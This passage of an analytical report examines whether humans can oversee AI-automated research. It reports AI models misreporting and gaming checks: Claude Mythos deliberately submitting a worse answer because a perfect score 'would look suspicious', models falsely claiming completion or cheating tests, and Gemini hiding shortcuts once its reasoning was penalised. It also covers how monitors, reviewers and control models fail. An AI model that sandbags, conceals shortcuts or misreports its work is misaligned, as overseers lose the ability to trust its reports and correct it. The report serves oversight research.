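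Højmark and colleagues also cite reports on newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was paying attention to the grader without saying so. In another case, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The argument about training does not require models to try to mislead a checker, as Claude Mythos plainly did here.

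False claims of completion affect an approver more directly. Bowkis and colleagues quote two rates from system cards, the documents companies publish about new models. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion in 29% of samples. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. They date from spring 2026, and both companies have released newer models since.

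A rate like 29% matters more when agents fail more often. If agents finished 46 tasks out of 100, in line with OpenAI's October estimate for two-to-four-hour tasks, and falsely claimed success on 29% of the other 54, they would report about 62 successes, a quarter of them false. The real share is probably lower, because Bowkis and colleagues observe that such behaviour gets worse on harder tasks, and impossible tasks are the extreme case.

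Google's example from October 2026 shows how training can make a model less open without making it behave better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before giving an answer. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

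*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by as much, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning grew from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen the count fall from 89 to 80 and thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

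The penalty discouraged any mention of a shortcut. An approver who sends back every report that admits a problem creates a similar incentive. If a laboratory trained its agents on those decisions, their reports might admit fewer problems even though their work contained just as many.

### What could make reports more accurate

The same results suggest that a laboratory can reduce the lean towards approval. When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewards honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, less often than the early version did under either belief. Honesty training may therefore work well on a model that is sensitive to its grader, if the grader can recognise honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that this honesty may not last if the model concludes that nobody is checking.

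Reinforcement learning may also matter less for some models than for others. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training on text and from supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. The team had expected otherwise, and cautions that this may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. If the finding holds for how a model writes reports, developers could improve the reports by providing better examples, though the people choosing the examples would still need to recognise a good report.

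A model's reasoning can also serve as a second account of its work if developers don't penalise what it writes there. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that an AI monitor was much better at detecting when a coding agent cheated if it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs. A year later, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what appears in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide something there. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has strong control over its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it didn't exist yet.

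More capable models may make fewer errors. In the example of the 100 reports, training on imperfect scores reduced the number of flawed reports that got past the approver from 10 to 8.2, even though the catch rate fell. Whether real training does the same depends on how many errors it removes and how many it disguises. Wen and colleagues found that training mostly disguised errors, but a newer model might be good enough at the task that training would remove more errors and disguise fewer.

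It may also be easier to train an agent to report its research faithfully than to do good research. Someone with the logs can check whether the report mentions that the refusal test was shortened, but deciding whether the shorter test was adequate takes judgement. A grader could compare reports with logs and reward agents for disclosing failed runs, abandoned filters and changed tests, though it would still have to judge which omissions matter.

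Such a grader would also miss things. Even with access to the logs and code, Luo and colleagues' AI auditor missed a third of the projects that reported results selectively. An agent trained against that auditor could learn to disclose more, or it could learn to select results in ways the auditor misses. The agent's scores would improve in both cases, so the developers would have to check some of the reports against the logs themselves to find out which it had learned.

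## What experts did when an AI agent favoured one option

Even an agent that disclosed every failed run and every changed test would have to make choices on which competent researchers disagree, such as how to measure success. It may argue for the option it favours. The person in charge defers to the agent if they take that option but might have chosen otherwise without the agent. Deferring to a competent adviser can be sensible, but someone who defers on most choices adds little of their own judgement to the result.

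*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how often experts defer to an AI agent. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the third belonged to its fellowship programme. The trial tested whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. People usually assume they do, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

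### The farm advisory service

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its farms. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The analysts worked with the agent for about an hour. Using data on the farms, they had to estimate the gain, give a confidence interval and recommend either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

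The experts had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the options for all five.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between the farms (levels adjustment) | Compare how the farms changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
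| Which farms the estimate covers | All members | Only the farms that enrolled |
| How much each farm counts | In proportion to its production | The same for every farm |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the choice can change the conclusion. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Yield per dollar would then rise by only 1.06/1.04 − 1, or about 2%. The service would clear the board's threshold if the analyst measured yield per hectare, but not if they measured yield per dollar.

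For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to promote its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. Nobody told the participants about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

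### Measuring influence without a right answer

Most research on overreliance counts how often people accept wrong advice from a machine or reject right advice. As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, this requires a correct answer, and the trial's decisions had none. Counting how often people agreed with the agent would not have worked either, because an analyst who chose difference-in-differences after the agent recommended it might have preferred that method anyway.

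Random assignment avoids this problem because the coin flip is unrelated to the merits of the options or the participants' own tastes. If the agent's lean had no influence, about the same share of people would have chosen yield per hectare whichever way the coin fell. A gap between the two groups larger than chance would produce is therefore the effect of the lean.

Let *a* be the share of people who choose option A when the agent favours A, and *b* the share who choose A when the agent favours B. The effect of the lean is *a* − *b*. Since the agent favours each option half the time, the overall rate of agreement with it is

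*a*/2 + (1 − *b*)/2 = 50% + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Across the four analytical decisions, the effect was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001), so participants agreed with the agent 50% + 72%/2 = 86% of the time. This holds even if one option is more popular than the other. For example, if 96% chose A when the agent favoured A and 24% chose A when it favoured B, the effect would also be 72 points and the average agreement 86%.

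The 86% figure is easy to misread, because participants who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it half the time. The 72-point difference is clearer. It implies that in at least 72% of decisions, the participant would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way. If those participants would have chosen an option on their own, the coin favoured that option half the time. The agent's lean may therefore have changed about 36% of the decisions compared with working alone.

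The sample of fifty people is small, but the effect is much larger than the margin of error, which would be about 19 points either way even if each person's four decisions carried no more information than one. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late can let researchers adjust the plan to fit early results, but that matters less here because comparing choices with coin flips is the obvious analysis, and it's hard to see how small adjustments could have produced an effect of 72 points.

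### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it (p = 0.069, 95% interval roughly −1 to +35 points). Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean could get people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as extending a service after finding that its gain was too small. The estimated effect was 23 points (p = 0.110). Both results are compatible with either a substantial influence or no influence.

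However, the agent could influence the recommendation without persuading the analyst about the recommendation itself. In an exploratory analysis, the assigned leans on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This is probably because the agent's lean influenced the choice of measure and method, those choices moved the estimate above or below the board's threshold, and the analyst then recommended what the estimate supported.

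The 82% figure is less reliable than the 72-point figure. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, which leaves about three participants for each, so a flexible prediction rule could partly fit chance patterns. Only repeating the study with new participants would settle this. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would work in the invented project too. An agent could recommend a particular maths test, a particular model size and the shorter refusal test, each for a respectable reason. The researcher could then apply their own standards to the results and approve the larger run without the agent ever arguing for it.

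### People who had already taken a side

Some participants stated a preference before they heard the agent's. When the agent then argued for the other option, 60% switched, compared with about 7% when it agreed with them (a difference of 53 percentage points, p < 0.001).

These participants were a minority. According to KIberblick, in 77% of the decisions the agent named its preferred option before the participant had taken a position. The 50 participants made four decisions each, so they could have spoken first in about 46 decisions. The agent would have disagreed in about half of those, so the 60% probably comes from a few dozen cases at most.

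KIberblick compares the agent's early statements to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. In anchoring, the first figure somebody mentions in a discussion pulls later estimates towards it. The comparison fits fairly well, although the agent also gave arguments, and many participants probably had no opinion yet to change.

凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts. Nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less, and all were new to farm productivity. Someone who had spent a career on crop yields might have had firmer views about how to measure them.

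### Persuasion, indifference or lost oversight

The participants may not have cared which option they used. An analyst with an hour to finish has little reason to argue about two equally defensible methods, and going along with the agent saves time. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But indifference does not easily explain why some people stated a preference and then dropped it. It would also be surprising in this task, because the four choices together could determine whether farmers kept the service. A careful analyst with no preference between two measures could have calculated both and reported whether the recommendation changed.

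Participants may also have found the agent's arguments convincing. The arguments were honest, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing a good argument. A capable adviser's opinion is also usually evidence about which option is better, and participants could not have known that this agent's preference was worthless as evidence because a coin flip had decided it.

The agent's case was one-sided. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and it would have argued for that option just as readily if the coin had landed differently. Participants who had heard both cases might still have followed the agent sometimes, but their choices would have depended more on the strength of the arguments.

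It is harder to say whether participants lost oversight. The trial contained no flawed proposals, so it did not measure how often participants would catch one. The agent would also have backed down if the data clearly contradicted it, which an agent with a stronger tendency to seek approval might not do. The trial does show that these experts' choices on open questions contained little information independent of the agent. This does no harm if the agent's preferences happen to be good, but if training has biased it towards options that make results look better, experts who defer to it would carry that bias into work published under their names.

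Even without a hidden instruction to favour an option, the agent tested by Herdagdelen and colleagues chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. Teams that use the same agent may therefore make the same choices and mistake this for independent agreement. Suppose ten analysts each choose between two equally popular methods. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten choose the same one is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or 0.2%. If they all work with an agent that favours one method, and each has an 86% chance of following it, the chance that all ten choose that method is 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warned of this false consensus and said safety reviews of AI could become less independent.

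Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents either give the best argument for each option or ask for the person's view first. The trial did not test whether either would work.

### How participants explained their choices

After the task, the researchers asked participants to justify their decisions. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

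The participants' answers don't quite show that they were unaware of the agent's influence. People asked to justify a method normally give the reasons for it, and would not necessarily add where they first heard those reasons. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately. And since the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was uncertain, those who considered the recommendation their own may have been partly right.

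Experts sometimes fail to notice what has influenced them, with or without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they did students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their professional judgement.

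A laboratory therefore can't measure deferral by asking its approvers how much they relied on the agent, or by checking whether their written reasons mention it. Turner makes a similar point about statements in which authors disclose their use of AI. He adds that an analysis can look sound, with all its code and calculations correct, and still depend on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

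### What the agent did well

A few people did the same task without the agent. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to work without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill, motivation or other respects. Still, a gap of 49 points is hard to dismiss, and it makes banning the agent to get independent judgements look unattractive. A manager who did so might receive ten analyses using ten different methods, with serious errors in five or six of them. The manager would probably do better to keep the agent for the code and get an independent opinion on the judgement calls another way.

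The comparison also shows why analysts naturally defer to an agent. When they see it avoid coding mistakes that they would have made, they have good reason to trust its code. They may then also trust it on questions such as whether to count large farms more heavily, where the quality of its code is not evidence of good judgement.

### When the advice was bad

In other experiments, the adviser promoted an option that was clearly worse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues recruited 233 people to consult an AI about hypothetical decisions. Some decisions were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each person faced three scenarios with four options each. The researchers designed one option to be best and three to be inferior, such as a product that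 did not exist or a subscription that would be hard to leave.

Participants rated the options, talked to one of three advisers for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first adviser was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim to promote one of the inferior options, and the third had the same aim plus a set of established manipulation tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) explains that the hidden aim was set as a score: the adviser would earn 100 points if the user ended up with the option it was promoting, 50 for another inferior one and none for the best.

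The journal PNAS published the study in September 2026. In it, the advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by about five to eight. For someone who would otherwise have had a 20% chance of preferring it, five times the odds means a 56% chance. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 points in the emotional ones. Adding manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

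The tactics may have made the adviser easier to spot, at least in the financial scenarios. The 2025 version reports how many people called each adviser helpful and how many mentioned unprompted that it might have an ulterior motive.

| Adviser | Helpful, financial | Suspicious, financial | Helpful, emotional | Suspicious, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 0% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 13.2% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
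| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 28.9% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

Users' satisfaction is a poor test of whether an adviser serves them. But the bad advisers in this experiment could recommend products that did not exist, and the one with tactics sometimes made up information. The agent in the farm trial could do neither. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles. Researchers judging a paper in their own field should be harder to mislead, although the experiment offers no evidence on how much harder.

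In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was provably better in every case. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one. According to a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), participants earned more if they invested better, so they had a reason to check. The better fund was not obvious at first sight.

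Suppose that 60% of people would have found the better fund without help. With the reported effects, about 80% would follow the chatbot when it was right, and about 30% would resist it when it was wrong. If we treat the chatbot's recommendation as the work under review, these figures are the pass rate and the catch rate, and they give a discrimination of 0.1. People who ignored the chatbot would have a pass rate and a catch rate of 60% each, which gives a discrimination of 0.2. So in this example, people would be worse at telling good advice from bad after talking to the chatbot than if they had ignored it.

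Greubel and colleagues also told some participants that a bank provided the chatbot, and disclosed the bank's interest, but this did not reduce the chatbot's influence. Human advisers whom the researchers paid to promote a fund had a significantly smaller effect than the chatbot. Labelling a report with a warning about the agent's possible bias may therefore change little unless the reader can also check the advice.

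### Finished work that its authors could not explain

People in these experiments could at least understand the choices they were being advised on. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, examined what happens when an agent's technical work contains a fundamental error. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task that a major US company had used to hire data scientists. The participants were five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. They had 30 minutes and a coding agent, whereas the job applicants had several days and no AI.

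The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute label. The agent does this badly when left alone. It might label employees as likely to leave if they work long hours and seldom meet their manager, and then train a model to predict that label from working hours and meetings with managers. With this error, which statisticians call label leakage, the model only has to reproduce the definition, so its reported accuracy is 90% or more but it provides no information about who will leave.

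Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had the leak. Ma and colleagues then asked participants about the work, including whether the data showed who had left and which variables the model used. Participants with more data-science expertise averaged 51% on understanding, and the others averaged 22%. Only two experts and no novices recognised the circularity in their own model. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the work to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

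The seven participants who understood their work best completed 30% of the required notebook on average, while the other eleven completed 76% (p = 0.015). Two designers submitted complete notebooks without realising that the crucial data were missing. An expert data scientist who answered every question about the work correctly had finished an eighth of it. The notebooks of those who understood their work best were somewhat more valid, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

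The time limit probably sharpened this trade-off. Given several days, the data scientist could have finished the notebook, and the designers could have asked the agent what its label meant. Ma and colleagues present the study as a source of hypotheses, and a sample of 20 people from one company can't support more than that. But an agent also creates this kind of time pressure when it produces a week of experiments overnight, and a manager who sees only finished notebooks would prefer the designers' work to the data scientist's.

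Participants who were more willing to trust and delegate to AI before the session were much more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were not clearly more complete or valid. AI was not fully reliable for checking the work either. The graders had to correct 15 of the 160 scores that a language model suggested, mostly because it had missed label leakage.

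Expertise mattered for understanding in this study, but experience did not reliably protect people from the agent's influence in the farm trial. These findings are compatible because everyone in the farm trial had training in the method and the agent offered them two defensible options, so their knowledge gave them little reason to object. Data-science expertise can help people recognise a circular model, but only if they open the notebook.

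### Approvers in a laboratory

None of these experiments studied people who repeatedly approve real AI research and have time, colleagues to consult and access to raw data. The farm trial came closest. It used experts, a current agent and a realistic analysis, but the data were synthetic and the agent's single recommendation affected no one. A researcher about to spend a large computing budget has more reason to question an agent, and can ask a colleague who has never spoken to it. Researchers also know the subject they are judging, which the analysts in the farm trial did not.

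In other respects, the laboratory is the harder setting. The analysts in the farm trial had the data and could ask the agent why it preferred one measure. When they deferred, they accepted the agent's side of a question they knew about. The researcher with the two-page report was not there when the agents replaced the refusal test, and the report presents only the result. Even a one-sided argument for the shorter test would have revealed that someone had made a choice. Without one, readers of a finished report can defer to the agents on a question without knowing that it came up.

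A laboratory could test how its own approvers behave by randomly assigning which option its agents favour on harmless choices, or by planting errors for reviewers to find. Approvers' behaviour might also change over a working day. Every participant in these studies took part in a short experiment, while an approver may have dozens of reports to review and grow tired of looking for problems.

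## What large numbers of reports do to review

Suppose an approver has six hours a day to review 30 research reports, which is 12 minutes each. A two-page report of about 1,000 words takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. That leaves eight minutes to open the logs, question the agent, think about what might be missing and decide.

Eight minutes may be enough to notice that a chart contradicts the text, but not to repeat any of the work. In the invented project, the original refusal test took three hours per model, the time it takes to review 15 reports. A computer would run most of the test, but a person would still have to set it up, confirm that it used the right model and interpret the result. If that took two hours of the approver's time, one replication a day would leave about eight minutes for each of the other 29 reports. Two replications would leave about four minutes for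 each of the other 28, just enough to read them, and three would leave no time for the other 27.

An approver with a fixed working day has to choose between checking a few reports properly and reading them all. At 60 reports a day, the approver would have two minutes left to check each one after reading it.

### More output than anyone can read

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 AI agents working around the clock would write about 10,000 times as much as a thousand full-time researchers could read. A leading model on current hardware produces roughly 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so the agents would produce about 10¹² tokens a day. The researchers would get through roughly 10⁸ words a day if they did nothing but read. If the number of agents grew as fast as the world's computing capacity, which has been growing about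 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

At a ratio of 10,000 to one, a two-page report would summarise about ten million words of work. Lermen expects that AI systems would have to write the summaries, and points out that this requires a reliable AI overseer, which alignment research has not yet produced.

The comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because an approver needs to read only the parts that would change the decision. Much of what agents write is working notes, abandoned code and repeated attempts, and a research director doesn't read those of human staff either. But even if only one word in a hundred mattered, the agents would still produce 100 times more relevant text than a thousand researchers could read, and someone would first have to separate it from the rest.

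In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have more lines to check. If engineers spent an hour a day reviewing each other's code in 2024, they would now need eight hours to review it with the same care, or they could spend only an eighth as long on each line. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

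AI does not seem to have freed up much time for checking, either. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported spending slightly less time on each type of task but producing considerably more.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often, and treats this as evidence that Claude's code works. Better code probably explains part of the decline. But staff would also make fewer corrections if they had stopped looking closely, so the rate alone isn't enough to show that the work has improved. Anthropic has begun to publish measures of how well it oversees its agents' actions, but according to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading laboratory publishes measures of whether its staff understand what the agents produce.

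Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in open-source software, where reviews are public. They analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

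These numbers are consistent with reviewers spreading the same effort over more code. If they had written as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the comment rate would have fallen to 35% of its earlier level. The rate may also have fallen because automated reviewers now make the routine remarks, and a count of comments is only a rough measure of attention.

The share of changes that a person reviewed at all was much steadier, at about 80% for changes without detected AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. An outsider who asked only whether a human had reviewed the code would therefore have seen little change, except in accounts that submit hundreds of changes with automation tools. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024, but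 the share later fell below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

### Whether oversight can keep pace

AI can also do some of the checking, so review need not be limited to what people have time to read. EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of the race between misbehaving AI systems and the people and AI systems trying to catch them.

The model divides the AI work that goes into building new AI into cooperative work, which tends to produce successors that support oversight, and uncooperative work, which tends to produce successors that resist it. Cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Developers use monitors, audits and retraining to find and correct misbehaviour, and cooperative AI helps them improve these tools. A developer who falls behind therefore loses some of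 the help needed to catch up.

Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, but admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Any one of three changes would bring the share just below it:

- half as much leakage;
- uncooperative systems that reproduce their traits about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones;
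- detection and repair that work three to six times better.

In the median failing run, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI contributes about ten times as much to AI development as people do. At a steady exponential growth rate, this happens about 1.4 years after the two contribute equally. The fastest failures take about five months. Unlike *AI 2027*, which has a committee vote, the model has no single moment of handover, so an approver would see a long series of similar, ordinary reports.

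The 25% figure is a rough forecast. The model assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which is not true today. The uncooperative share would stay small if most misbehaviour did not spread, but large variations in how well it spreads could make the outcome much worse.

EleutherAI did find support for one prediction, that newer audits of the same AI model would find more misbehaviour than older ones. A clean result may therefore partly reflect an outdated audit. In the simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but every good trajectory has a bad one that looks almost the same. An approver who relied on the reported rate would sometimes approve the bad one.

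### Reviewers who stop looking

People may also check reports less carefully than their time allows. Automation bias can lead them to accept a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem left out of the machine's output. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines over a long session. People who no longer do a task can lose the skill needed to judge it.

Psychologists described these problems long before research agents existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation, and so is least prepared in the rare cases where the machine fails and the operator has to take over. Lermen cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey for a related pattern, in which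 people stop double-checking an automated process after its first few results are right.

A calculation shows why approvers might stop checking. Suppose one report in five is flawed and an approver catches half of the flawed ones. The approver then finds a flaw in one report in ten, on average. If the agents improve until only one report in 100 is flawed, the approver finds a flaw in one in 200, or about one every seven working days at 30 reports a day. Almost every check in between confirms that the work was fine. An approver who skipped the checks would save time and see no harm from it, because nobody tells the approver about the flaws that got through.

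Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents put more strain on reviewers than earlier machines did. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can follow, especially one who is also trying to finish their own work, as supervisors often are. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. In one study Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

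Tired reviewers could also affect how the agents behave. If a company trains its agents using approvals as a measure of success, the agents learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make it even easier to approve work without checking it. Training on human approval already tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and here the reviewers would miss more errors as training continued.

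One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These points show that the task is harder, but people may still get better at it. Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment of their own, and settling the question would require following the same reviewers for months.

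### What experiments with AI have measured

The best experiment on skill tested people who were still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers to learn a new programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the 52 developers were mostly junior and had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. The assistant could see their code and produce a correct solution whenever they asked.

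Developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it (p = 0.01). The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked them to find and explain errors in code, much as a reviewer must. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted them into six groups.

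| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
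| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Participants who had the AI write everything were fastest, but scored 28 points below the average for people without AI. Those who asked it only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI and were still fairly quick. Participants chose their own approach, so stronger or more curious developers may have asked better questions. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people.

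The experiment measured what people failed to learn, not whether experts lose skills they already have. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show what participants would have known a month later. Participants also used a chat assistant rather than an agent that works alone for hours. The result is most worrying for a laboratory's future approvers, because a junior researcher who delegates from the first day may never learn to spot the errors that today's senior staff learned to spot by making them.

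For all three effects, some of the evidence comes from work with AI and some from older kinds of automation.

| Effect | Evidence from work with AI | Evidence carried over from older automation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Professionals submitted 15 models built with a coding agent, and 11 contained the same fundamental error | Research on medical decision aids |
| Declining vigilance | Users' accounts of approval fatigue, and fewer review comments per line of code | Research on people who monitor automated processes |
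| Loss of skill | Developers with an assistant learned less about a new library | Bainbridge's argument about operators who lose practice |

The evidence on vigilance is the weakest. None of it measures how an approver's ability to catch flaws in AI research changes over a day or a year. Results from older automation may not transfer well either. A person monitoring a machine often has to watch continuously, while an approver can set a report aside and return to it later. But machine operators also tend to find out quickly when something has gone wrong, and an approver may never learn that a report was flawed.

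Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and regular work without AI to maintain skills. They also suggest reserving human approval for decisions that need judgement and letting machines verify the rest. If automatic checks could handle 20 of the 30 daily reports, the approver would have 36 minutes for each of the other ten, though how well this worked would depend heavily on who sorted the reports.

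### Ten favourable studies

An approver who read every report carefully would still have to combine them into an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues treat this assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The estimate should be calibrated, meaning that of many systems rated at 1% risk, about one in 100 should turn out to be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the combined estimate can be badly wrong even if every report is correct.

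Suppose a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone tests it. Agents run ten studies. A safe model passes each study with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. The model passes all ten.

Each pass is three times as likely if the model is safe (0.9/0.3). If the studies are independent, ten passes are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The remaining risk that the model is unsafe is 1/(1 + 59,049), or about 1 in 59,000.

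Now suppose that all ten studies used the shorter refusal test, and that there is a 10% chance that this test can't tell safe models from unsafe ones. In that case, any model passes each study with probability 0.9. The probability that an unsafe model passes all ten is

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰.

For a safe model, the probability of these ten results is 0.9¹⁰ whether or not the test works. The probability for an unsafe model is just over 0.1 times as large, so the risk is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. This is more than 5,000 times the risk calculated from the same ten results by assuming they are independent.

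| Studies passed | Risk if the studies are independent | Risk with a 10% chance that the shared test is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |

When studies all depend on the same doubtful test, extra studies soon stop helping, and even a thousand passes would leave the risk at about 9%. Examining the test would help much more. If that reduced the chance that the test is useless from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1%.

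If releasing a dangerous model did a hundred times as much harm as releasing a safe one did good, release would make sense only when the chance that the model was dangerous was below 1 in 101. An approver would then release the model if they treated the ten studies as independent, but not if they accounted for the shared test.

A faulty test may still provide some information. Suppose that, if the shorter test is faulty, an unsafe model passes each study with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. The risk would then be about 1 in 570, low enough to release the model by the same standard, though still 100 times the figure for independent studies. The risk depends heavily on how badly the shared assumption could fail, which the ten pass marks don't show.

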